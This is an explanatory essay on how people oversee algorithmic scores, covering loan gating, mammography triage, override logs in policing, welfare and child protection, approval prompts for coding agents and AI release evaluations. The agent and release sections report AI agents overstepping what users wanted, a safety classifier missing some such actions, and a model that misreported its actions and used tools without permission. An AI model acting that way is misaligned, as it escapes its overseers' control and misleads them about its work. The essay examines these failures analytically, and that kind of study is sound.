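Suppose a Fernhill officer can agree with a recommendation in one click, but must write two paragraphs and wait for a supervisor's approval to override it. The officer puts Ms Osei's risk at 9 per cent instead of 12, so approving her application seems right, but only just. Twenty minutes of paperwork may be enough to make the officer let the refusal stand. Correcting an obvious error in her file would still seem worth the trouble. The rule therefore mainly deters overrides that officers are moderately confident about, some of which would have been correct. Requiring reasons does discourage overrides based on a hunch, as bank examiners want, but it would be fairer to require reasons for agreement too.

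Blame can be just as unequal. If the officer approves Ms Osei and she defaults, the file shows that the officer disregarded a warning, which can lead to a reprimand. A refusal almost certainly can't, because nobody will ever find out whether she would have repaid. In child protection, fear of blame may push workers to investigate, because a worker who closes a high-scoring report can face an inquiry if the child later comes to harm.

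The experiments described so far do little to test these pressures. Sele and Chugunova's participants could change an estimate without giving a reason, and an inaccurate prediction cost them at most a bonus of 15 Swiss francs. People may therefore defer more in workplaces with paperwork and inquiries than they do in laboratories. Some decision-makers may also prefer not to see an AI system's reasoning when their money and morals are at stake, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*.

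Checking also becomes less rewarding as the system improves. If checking a file takes ten minutes and one recommendation in ten is wrong, a competent officer finds an error for every 100 minutes of work. If one in 200 is wrong, finding an error takes more than 33 hours. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's conclusion that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate human overseers as AI systems become more reliable. The rare failures can still be harmful. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard draws a similar lesson from Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, in which an AI system's impressive performance hid the fact that people relied on it too much.

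### Losing skill and feedback

An officer who follows the score for years may lose the ability to judge cases without it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the task themselves, but the AI system now does the task for them. This is an argument rather than a measurement, though some evidence from medicine supports it. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on endoscopy, the examination of organs with a small camera, which indicates that repeatedly deferring to AI recommendations can make physicians worse at diagnosis without them.

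The form of the advice may affect how quickly people stop using their own judgement. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a game experiment in which some signals told players what to do and others only alerted them to something important. Players substituted the instructions for their own judgement, whereas the alerts encouraged them to think. One participant admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the instructions "without calculating". The instructions often improved decisions at the time, so an organisation that looks only at current results could miss the loss of skill.

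Officers also need feedback to learn when a score is unreliable, and following the score deprives them of it. Fernhill learns outcomes only for people it lent to. An officer who refuses everyone above the cut-off never finds out whether any of them would have repaid, so has no evidence for overriding the next refusal and follows the score again.

Feedback helps, but perhaps only partly. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. This may have weakened cognitive surrender, but a faulty chatbot still made people less accurate.

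### When people reject good advice

People also ignore algorithms they would do better to follow, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Xu and Dean mention a study in which machine-learning recommendations did not help clinicians choose antidepressants more accurately. Clinicians with the recommendations performed significantly worse than the system alone, so they must have rejected some good advice. Xu and Dean also cite studies that found risk scores had little overall effect on judges' detention and sentencing decisions. The caseworkers who ignored software for placing jobseekers may be another example, if the recommendations they ignored were good.

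People are more likely to be averse to an algorithm after seeing it fail. Sele and Chugunova describe earlier experiments in which people became sceptical of an algorithm after learning that it could err, although they seemed readier to forgive human mistakes. People who had received no feedback on the algorithm's performance were either indifferent to it or preferred it. This may explain why Sele and Chugunova found no aversion in their own study, where participants knew the average error but never saw a particular estimate turn out to be wrong. In another study they cite, 88 per cent of people chose an almost perfect algorithm over a human adviser.

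Reviewers who already have their own view are also harder to influence. In one experiment described by Agudo and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and its accuracy rate of 68 per cent. They changed their predictions in only a minority of cases. Making their own predictions first and seeing the program's modest accuracy rate may both have contributed. By contrast, the Zurich experiment showed that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its output.

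In the MIT Solve experiment, expert evaluators were no more resistant to the recommendations than non-experts, although they might be expected to trust their own judgement and spot bad reasoning. How evaluators used the recommendations mattered more than their expertise. Those who clicked more on the recommendations to fail a proposal for objective reasons were also more likely to override them. Lane and colleagues interpret this as a sign of scrutiny, but people who already disagreed may have clicked more while looking for support.

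The same person can defer to a score in some cases and resist it in others. In another of Green and Chen's experiments, which Agudo and colleagues summarise, participants were more likely to follow an algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. A reviewer with this pattern could have an ordinary overall override rate while correcting the system's errors for one group and leaving them uncorrected for another.

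## How do scores decide what reaches a human, including the actions and releases of AI systems?

A score often determines which files reach a loan officer, who can follow or reject a score only in those files. No analyst sees the red applications, for example. Scores also order queues and set how much human attention each case gets. Reviewers can therefore be careful, well informed and free of automation bias, yet have no say in most outcomes.

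### Fifty out of a thousand

Suppose Fernhill advertises for new loan officers and 1,000 people apply. Software scores every application and sends the top 50 to a hiring manager, without their scores. She reads all 50 closely and invites ten to an interview. The scores have no influence on her choice among the 50, so an audit of her decisions alone would not detect their effect on who gets hired. But the software had already rejected the other 950 applicants.

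The score is decisive in fewer than 950 cases, because she would have rejected many of those applicants herself. Suppose she would have invited 4 per cent of them, or 38 people. A passing score would have changed the result for those 38, and a failing score would have changed it for the ten she did invite. If scores on both sides of the cut-off are plausible for everyone, the score is decisive in 48 cases, or 4.8 per cent. Fernhill can tell from its records that 950 people got no human judgement, but not how many of them lost an interview as a result, because nobody looked at their files.

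A queue can have the same effect without any cut-off. Suppose Fernhill's software flags 100 loan applications a week as possible fraud and ranks them by score, and two investigators can check 30, starting from the top. The application in 31st place waits until the next week, when about 30 new ones rank above it, so it may never be checked. Nobody at Fernhill decided that 30 was the right number. If one investigator falls ill, they can check only 15, and an application that would have been checked the week before is missed, even with the same score.

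### A gate tested against outcomes

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a score could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support.

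In the procedure Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the image without the marks. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

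The developers had set up the system to give each score to about a tenth of scans. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 7.2 per cent scored 10 in the trial, so about 92 per cent of women in the AI group had one reader instead of two. If the software failed to analyse a scan, the woman got the usual two readers. Radiologists carried out 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

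The women screened with AI did at least as well as the others. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, *The Lancet*, 2026) counted the cancers found at screening and the "interval cancers" that doctors diagnosed later, before the next screening or within two years. Screening found 80.5 per cent of these cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer. Interval cancers were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but this difference could easily be chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20 per cent more interval cancers, and the results make an increase that large unlikely.

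The AI group's figure of 80.5 per cent is higher mostly because screening found cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden for the whole follow-up period. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Adding those found at screening (338 and 262) gives 420 cancers against 355, although random assignment should have produced similar numbers. Finding the extra cancers early could save lives, or it could lead to treatment for some that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive kind of early growth was no more common. A real benefit is therefore the more likely explanation.

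The trial also tested the gate together with the scores and marks on the screen, so its results do not separate their effects. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people. Removing that reader from most scans would probably have caused a few cancers to be missed on its own, but the scores and marks seem to have more than made up for it. The researchers hoped the visible score would make radiologists slower to raise an alarm over low-risk scans and quicker to do so over high-risk ones.

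Radiologists still decided which women to recall for further tests. The software flagged the 1.2 per cent of scans it rated riskiest, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. The score therefore fully determined how many radiologists read each scan but had much less influence on who was recalled.

The researchers also set a safety limit in advance. After about 80,000 women had joined, they checked whether screening with AI was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, the lowest rate they would accept. It was finding 6.1, compared with 5.1 for double reading without AI. But screening with AI could have found 40 per cent fewer cancers than double reading and still passed this check, so the comparison between the two groups is much better evidence that the gate was safe.

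Letting a score decide can therefore be justified, and can even be better than the human routine it replaces, at least for one AI system in one Swedish programme with 16 radiologists. Few gates have evidence this good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials. Mistaken rejections are also easier to discover in screening than in hiring, because a cancer that the single reader missed will often become apparent later, whereas Fernhill never learns how well any of its 950 rejected applicants would have worked.

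### Approving the actions of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Some steps can do lasting damage, so developers often have the agent prompt a person to allow or refuse a command before running it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

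Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so neither figure proves that users are careless. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed, so they evidently don't approve everything, although a person can dislike a plan without seeing any danger in it.

Anthropic got clearer evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the organisers recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

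If the commands had been real, a human in the loop would have changed the result about one time in seven. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may look harder at a command that could delete their own files. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Many users had already stopped approving every command themselves. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off. The Decoder reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions and that experienced users give the agent even more freedom.

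Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, is a gate with several levels:

- The agent may read and search files freely, and it may do anything that the user has specifically allowed in advance.
- It may also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo those changes later.
- Everything else, such as running system commands or fetching web pages, goes to a classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked.

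The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully and may let the action through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the overstepping ones. The two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of the overstepping ones.

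If an agent takes 10,000 ordinary actions and ten that overstep, the first stage alone would cause 850 needless interruptions and miss perhaps one of the ten. Using both stages would cause 40 needless interruptions and miss about two. Anthropic chose to use both stages for everyone in auto mode, much as Fernhill's managers choose one cut-off for all applicants. The roughly 800 extra interruptions from using only the first stage would bring back the tiring prompts that auto mode is meant to replace.

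The 17 per cent is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic's sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. It omits any overstepping action that an employee let through and nobody noticed later, and the tester experiment suggests that people let a great deal through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

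Anthropic also ran the classifier on the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester experiment, and it blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers had approved 800 of those. They caught only six that the classifier allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the number blocked to 943 and still let 110 through. A better reviewer would catch more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which real customers depend on.

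After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving each action. The user therefore looks mainly at actions that the classifier blocks. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, no prompt appears, and the user has no particular reason to check it.

### When an AI system gives the grades

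Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, scoring each from 0 to 10 for how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work, so some of this gap may be due to differences in the tasks.

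The figures also depend on the AI model that graded the sessions. Developers often use AI judges because nobody has time to read thousands of long sessions. A judge's grade is itself a score, and even a small error rate can distort a comparison of rare events. Suppose the judge finds every seriously harmful session but also wrongly labels 2 per cent of the others as seriously harmful. The true rates would then be about 4.4 per cent for manual approval and 0.4 per cent for auto mode, so the true rate for manual approval would be eleven times as high, although the measured rate is less than three times as high. An error that affected one mode more than the other could shrink the gap or even reverse it.

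The remedy is to have people grade a sample of the same sessions without seeing the judge's grades, then compare their grades with the judge's. Several people should grade each session, because how much they disagree with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. Anthropic's post describes no such comparison for its harm grades. The test on 52 overstepping actions used human labels, but to evaluate the classifier rather than the judge.

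When a question is partly a matter of opinion, such as which of two research proposals is better, an AI judge's agreement with experts should be compared with guessing and with another expert's agreement, rather than with perfect agreement. Suppose experts choose the better proposal in each of 100 pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 60. If guessing would agree on about 50 and another expert on 75, the judge is about 10 pairs better than guessing and 15 short of human performance.

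Such a judge would be poor at selecting what people read. Suppose a research team has eight proposals but time to read only one, so it has the judge pick a winner through three knockout rounds. If the judge favours the best proposal 60 per cent of the time in each round, that proposal reaches the team with a probability of 0.6³, or 22 per cent. The probability would be 42 per cent with a judge that was right 75 per cent of the time, and 12.5 per cent with coin tosses. With either judge, the team would usually read the wrong proposal, however carefully they read it.

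A judge that is poor at comparing proposals might be very good at determining whether an agent deleted a database, which is a much easier question. Human labels for one task are therefore of little use for estimating the same judge's reliability on another.

### Test results and the decision to release a model

AI developers also use scores to decide whether to release a model to the public. They run evaluations, sets of test tasks that measure, for example, how often a model misreports its own work or how well it can break into computers. People then look at the results and decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards at each stage, including tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it) when the company starts using a model internally. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI had a "blocking alignment evaluation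 process before internal use", so a bad enough result could prevent even the company's own staff from using a model.

Any gate of this kind needs a rule for unclear results. In August 2026, OpenAI announced after internal tests that it "cannot rule out" that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* calls the evidence preliminary. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. If the rule had required proof that the model was dangerous, the same results might not have led to either step.

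A month later, test results helped to stop a release altogether. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than the previous model in two areas. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model.

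The evidence that tests influenced the decision is stronger here than for most signed decisions. OpenAI had already planned a launch, and it gave up a more capable product for reasons its own tests had revealed. It would probably have gone ahead if the results had been better. Other pressures may have contributed. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time when companies faced demands to answer for misuse of their models. One cancelled launch also doesn't show how often OpenAI has released a model despite poor results, which we would need to know to judge how reliably poor results block a release.

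People also had to decide what standard the model had to meet. Jain's explanation combines a comparison with the previous model and a judgement that the new one was not reliable enough. Neither press account mentions a numerical cut-off. Comparing each model with the last is sensible because it can reveal a decline even when nobody can say what rate of deception is acceptable. But a model that matches a bad predecessor is still bad, and declines too small to block any single release could add up. A fixed minimum would prevent that only if it were demanding, unlike the Swedish trial's limit of 3 cancers per 1,000.

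## What do override records show, and what can they not show?

If software stores both its recommendation and the reviewer's decision, the log can be used to calculate an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the two matched. The override rate is the share in which they differed. Organisations can produce both figures easily, and critics and defenders of scoring systems both quote them. Published agreement rates run from about 60 per cent to more than 99, but the same rate can result whether reviewers copy the recommendation or reach the same decision independently.

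### Spain's 95 per cent

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a form with information from the woman, the man, witnesses and documents, and the software assigns a risk level. Police must take specific protection measures at each level. According to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which contains the current rules, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women by January 2025. Europa Press's *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género* (2026) reports 106,992 active cases in November 2026, of which 1,046, or about 1 per cent, were at high or extreme risk.

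*La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by the system's developers, explains how overrides worked under the earlier rules. After each assessment, the software summarised the officer's answers and prompted the officer to agree or disagree with the automatic level. An officer who disagreed could choose another level but had to give reasons. The book reports that officers agreed about 95 per cent of the time, citing a work from 2014. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) relies on the same work. Officials also gave this figure to the New York Times, whose investigation also appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The officials may have had a newer count, but the published figure comes from the 2014 work, which predates the ministry's replacement of the forms.

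Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concludes from the 95 per cent that officers treat the level as more than a recommendation and delegate their decision to the system. It describes the figure as the share of officers who leave the level unchanged, but it is actually the share of assessments in which the level was unchanged. Every officer might change one level in 20, or a few officers might make all the changes.

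The conclusion about delegation may be right, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because the software calculates the level from the officer's own answers. An officer who believes a woman is in grave danger will probably have ticked the boxes that lead to a high level, and will then agree with the result. An officer who dislikes the result could also go back and change a doubtful answer, which would change the level without being logged as an override.

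Overrides aren't always a sign of careful review either. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the software rated a woman's risk as low, and officers of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, lowered it to "not appreciated" without making further inquiries. In September 2020, Spain's National High Court found against the Interior Ministry because the Guardia Civil had protected her inadequately. In an override log, this case would look like evidence that officers exercise independent judgement.

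The rules in force since 30 June 2025 abolish the "not appreciated" level and allow officers to change a level only upwards, based on signs that the form does not cover. This protects women from careless reductions, but an officer who thinks a level is too high has to accept it, and the log will record this as agreement. Any new agreement rate will therefore not be comparable with the old 95 per cent.

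Figures on later violence do not show whether officers override too rarely. The Star reports that about 8 per cent of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14 per cent of those at low risk reported further harm. In 55 of the 98 killings covered by a judicial review, VioGén had rated the woman at negligible or low risk. These were terrible misses, but because only about 1 per cent of active cases are rated at high or extreme risk, many of the women killed will have had lower ratings even if the system ranks risk fairly well. An override could have prevented a miss only if something in the case pointed to the danger, and the totals do not show how often that was true.

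*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) reports that VioGén is better at identifying low risk than high risk. The great majority of women it rates as low risk suffer no further attack. Police protection probably prevents some of the attacks it predicts, which makes some correct high ratings look wrong. The researchers also found signs that women born outside Spain receive less protection, or less effective protection, but they lacked the data to be confident.

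More information may follow, because in November 2026 Spain's Transparency Council gave the ministry ten days to hand over records of technical faults in both versions of the system (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*). The ministry is also preparing another risk protocol, which the next government will have to launch (Borraz, 2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*).

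### Polish job centres and American insurance claims

Poland had an even higher agreement rate. From 2014, its job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what kinds of help they could get. A counsellor entered a person's answers, the software calculated the profile, and the counsellor could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that counsellors changed fewer than one profile in 100. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the system in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year. As in Spain, the official who could override the result had also entered the data, so agreement of more than 99 per cent does not show how often counsellors would have chosen a different profile without the software.

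The evidence about the American health insurer Cigna is stronger because it includes the time reviewers took. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 on software that compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna would accept for it. If the diagnosis and the test or treatment did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a way to pay routine claims faster and pointed out that the patients had already received their treatment.

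Cigna's software applied a matching rule rather than a probability score, but the doctor's signature served the same purpose as a loan officer's. Nobody can open and read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The doctors would presumably have signed almost any refusal the software put in the batch, so the software decided these claims. The refusals may still have been correct under the patients' policies, but that is a separate question about the rule's accuracy.

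### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Judges have departed from scores much more freely. A 2011 Kentucky law required them to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

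Alex Albright studied who benefited from the judges' discretion. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) mentions that part of the racial gap in Albright's study arose because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often.

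That second cause can produce a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 Black low-risk defendants, and its judge follows the default of release for 80 per cent of each group. Another county has 40 white and 60 Black low-risk defendants, and its judge follows the default for 50 per cent of each group. Together the judges release 92 of the 130 white defendants (71 per cent) but only 38 of the 70 Black defendants (54 per cent). An audit looking only for unequal treatment by individual judges would miss this gap. The size of the problem in Kentucky is uncertain, since Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after allowing for regional trends.

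Judges in Virginia see risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The public safety gains the designers expected did not appear.

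The leniency may have been deliberate. Young people reoffend more often, so youth tends to raise a risk score, but a judge may also consider a young person less to blame. Anyone who calls the leniency a failure to follow the score assumes that only risk matters in sentencing.

A score can influence a sentence even when the judge overrides it. Suppose a judge in Virginia would have given nine months without a score, but sees a high score with a recommendation of 18 months and settles on 12. The log records a departure from the recommendation, even though the score added three months to the sentence.

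### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The most informative override records come from child protection in Allegheny County, where a software fault produced a test. Since August 2016, the county's call workers have used the Family Screening Tool when deciding which reports to investigate. For each child in a report, one statistical model estimates the probability that the authorities will remove the child from home, and another estimates the probability that somebody will report the family again. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20. The call worker sees only the highest of these scores, which for a report on four children is the highest of eight.

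If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows the label "mandatory screen-in", but a worker may still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves. Workers can also consult the caller's report and the county's records on the family.

For some time, the live system used incorrect values for some facts about families, often a zero where the records contained something else. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. After the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. They examined 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding reports that the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

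Workers did respond to the tool by changing which reports they investigated. The overall share they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has staff for. But among reports that met the correctly calculated standard for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

However, workers did not follow the displayed score blindly. They investigated 66 per cent of reports that carried the mandatory label on screen, but only 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. They were less good at spotting scores that were too high, except near the top of the scale.

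Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score had caused the rise from 58 to 71 per cent, workers should have investigated a smaller share when that score was low. Perhaps workers learned to pay more attention to family records in general by using the tool, or perhaps there were too few badly wrong scores to detect a difference.

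Workers in Allegheny were well placed to catch the tool's errors. The correct facts were still in the county's records, so a worker who looked could see the history missing from the score. The workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, which cannot be determined from the records up to 2017. The fault also affected families with particular kinds of history, so it was not a randomised experiment.

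### The racial gap in Allegheny

A later study of the same tool, by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and others, compared workers' real decisions with a simulation in which the county investigates every child in the tool's high-risk group. In the simulation, the county would have investigated 71.0 per cent of Black children and 51.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When workers made the decisions using the tool, the rates were 61.8 and 52.8 per cent, a gap of 9 points. The study became well known for finding that workers had narrowed the gap from 20 points to 9, although the 20-point gap existed only in the simulation.

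The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors in how they identified individual children and active cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations with corrected data:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
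| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding holds, because the gap is still much smaller with workers than in the simulation. But the gap was about as small before they had the tool, so the workers stopped the tool from widening the gap but did not shrink the one that already existed.

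The simulation investigates more families, covering 58 per cent of all children, which might inflate the gap. However, a rough check using the corrected data shows that the tool alone also does worse than the workers at a stricter cut-off. If the county had investigated only the children with the mandatory label, it would have investigated 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points with far fewer investigations.

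A smaller gap is good for children only if workers are leaving the right families alone, and the evidence on this is poor. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0 to 46.5 per cent), but in the corrected one the workers were slightly ahead (50.4 to 48.4 per cent). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that the tool predicts removal from home and new reports, whereas workers try to judge something else. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that a tool meant to improve decisions has made them more complex and left call screeners to correct its biases.

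The workers' reported investigation rate for Black children fell from 61.8 to 50.2 per cent in the correction because the researchers changed the data and the rules for excluding cases. The workers' decisions were the same. An agreement rate calculated from logs depends on similar choices, so anyone who publishes one should explain which cases it covers.

### Why a high agreement rate proves little

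Suppose Fernhill's software scores 1,000 loan applications and recommends refusing 200 of them. The officers refuse 196 of the 200. This agreement rate of 98 per cent doesn't show how many decisions the score changed.

Fernhill's log shows 200 recommended refusals, 196 refusals and 4 overrides. Two different versions of Fernhill could produce this log. In one, the officers read every file with care, and most of the 200 applicants have unpaid debts or too little income. The officers would have refused 190 of them without the score, so it changed about 6 decisions. In the other, the officers barely look at the files and would have refused only 100 without the score, so it changed about 96.

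The word "about" allows for people whom the officers approved because of the score. A high risk score might, for example, have prompted a closer look that turned out well. If the officers would have refused the 4 approved applicants without the score, it changed 14 decisions in the first version and 104 in the second. These numbers compare decisions made with and without a score, whereas decisiveness compares decisions made with different scores. Decisiveness may therefore differ somewhat, but an auditor can't determine it from the log either.

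An override rate does limit how often the score can have been decisive. If a worse score never helps an applicant, an officer who approves an application despite a recommended refusal would also have approved it with a better score, so the score was not decisive in that case. A low agreement rate is more informative than a high one because it sets a lower ceiling. At Fernhill, the score can have been decisive for at most 98 per cent of the recommended refusals, which rules out almost nothing. In Allegheny, where workers investigated 66 per cent of the reports labelled mandatory, the ceiling is 66 per cent.

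Narrowing the range further requires evidence about what reviewers would have done without the tool. Allegheny's records from before the tool show that workers investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory. They later investigated 71 per cent, which suggests that the tool changed the result for roughly 13 in every 100 such reports, if nothing else changed at the same time. Randomised trials can avoid that assumption.

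An audit should also calculate the agreement rate separately for each recommendation, because the overall rate can hide how often officers reverse refusals. If Fernhill's officers also approve all 800 applicants whom the software recommends approving, the overall agreement rate is 99.6 per cent. If the software had instead recommended refusing only 10 of the 1,000 applicants, and the officers had reversed 5 of those refusals and approved everyone else, the overall rate would still be 99.5 per cent, although the officers had reversed half of the recommended refusals.

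### What else a log can reveal

The time between opening and signing a case is often the most useful entry. If reading a Fernhill file takes 20 minutes and officers sign most refusals within 30 seconds, they are probably not reading the files. A long time proves less, since the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. Short times can also mislead if officers read documents on paper or discuss cases before opening the form, so an auditor should first watch how they work. Some logs also record whether the reviewer opened the score. In the child protection trial described in *Better Together?*, workers consulted the tool in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

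Auditors should also count overrides by direction. Forty overrides in 1,000 Fernhill applications could mean 20 in each direction, or 40 refusals of people whom the software had passed. In the second case, reviewers reversed none of the software's refusals. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study from Maryland, where human mistakes had led to wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences, but tended to discount mistakenly severe ones. A single agreement rate for both kinds of error would have hidden this difference.

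Counting overrides by group can reveal the pattern that Albright found in Kentucky, but the people compared must have similar scores and files. If Fernhill's officers reverse 10 per cent of refusals for applicants over 40 and 3 per cent for younger ones, the officers may be prejudiced, or the older applicants may more often send in proof of savings. Reading a sample of the files would help to tell which.

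Differences between reviewers are easiest to interpret when the organisation assigns cases at random. Suppose two Fernhill officers each receive a random half of the recommended refusals, and one reverses 2 per cent while the other reverses 15 per cent. Chance variation aside, at least 13 in every 100 of these applicants would have got a different result from the other officer. The first officer may be too deferential or the second too generous, and the log doesn't show which. If both reversed 2 per cent, the log still wouldn't show whether they had reviewed the cases carefully.

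A better sign that people are checking the score is that they override it more often where it is known to be weak. Allegheny's workers declined to investigate 43 per cent of the reports that carried the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 34 per cent of all reports that carried it. Fernhill could make a similar comparison for applicants whose credit limits are missing from the bureau's data. If officers reverse 2 per cent of refusals whether or not the limit is missing, they are probably not noticing the problem. The comparison cannot show how officers handle weaknesses that Fernhill has not discovered.

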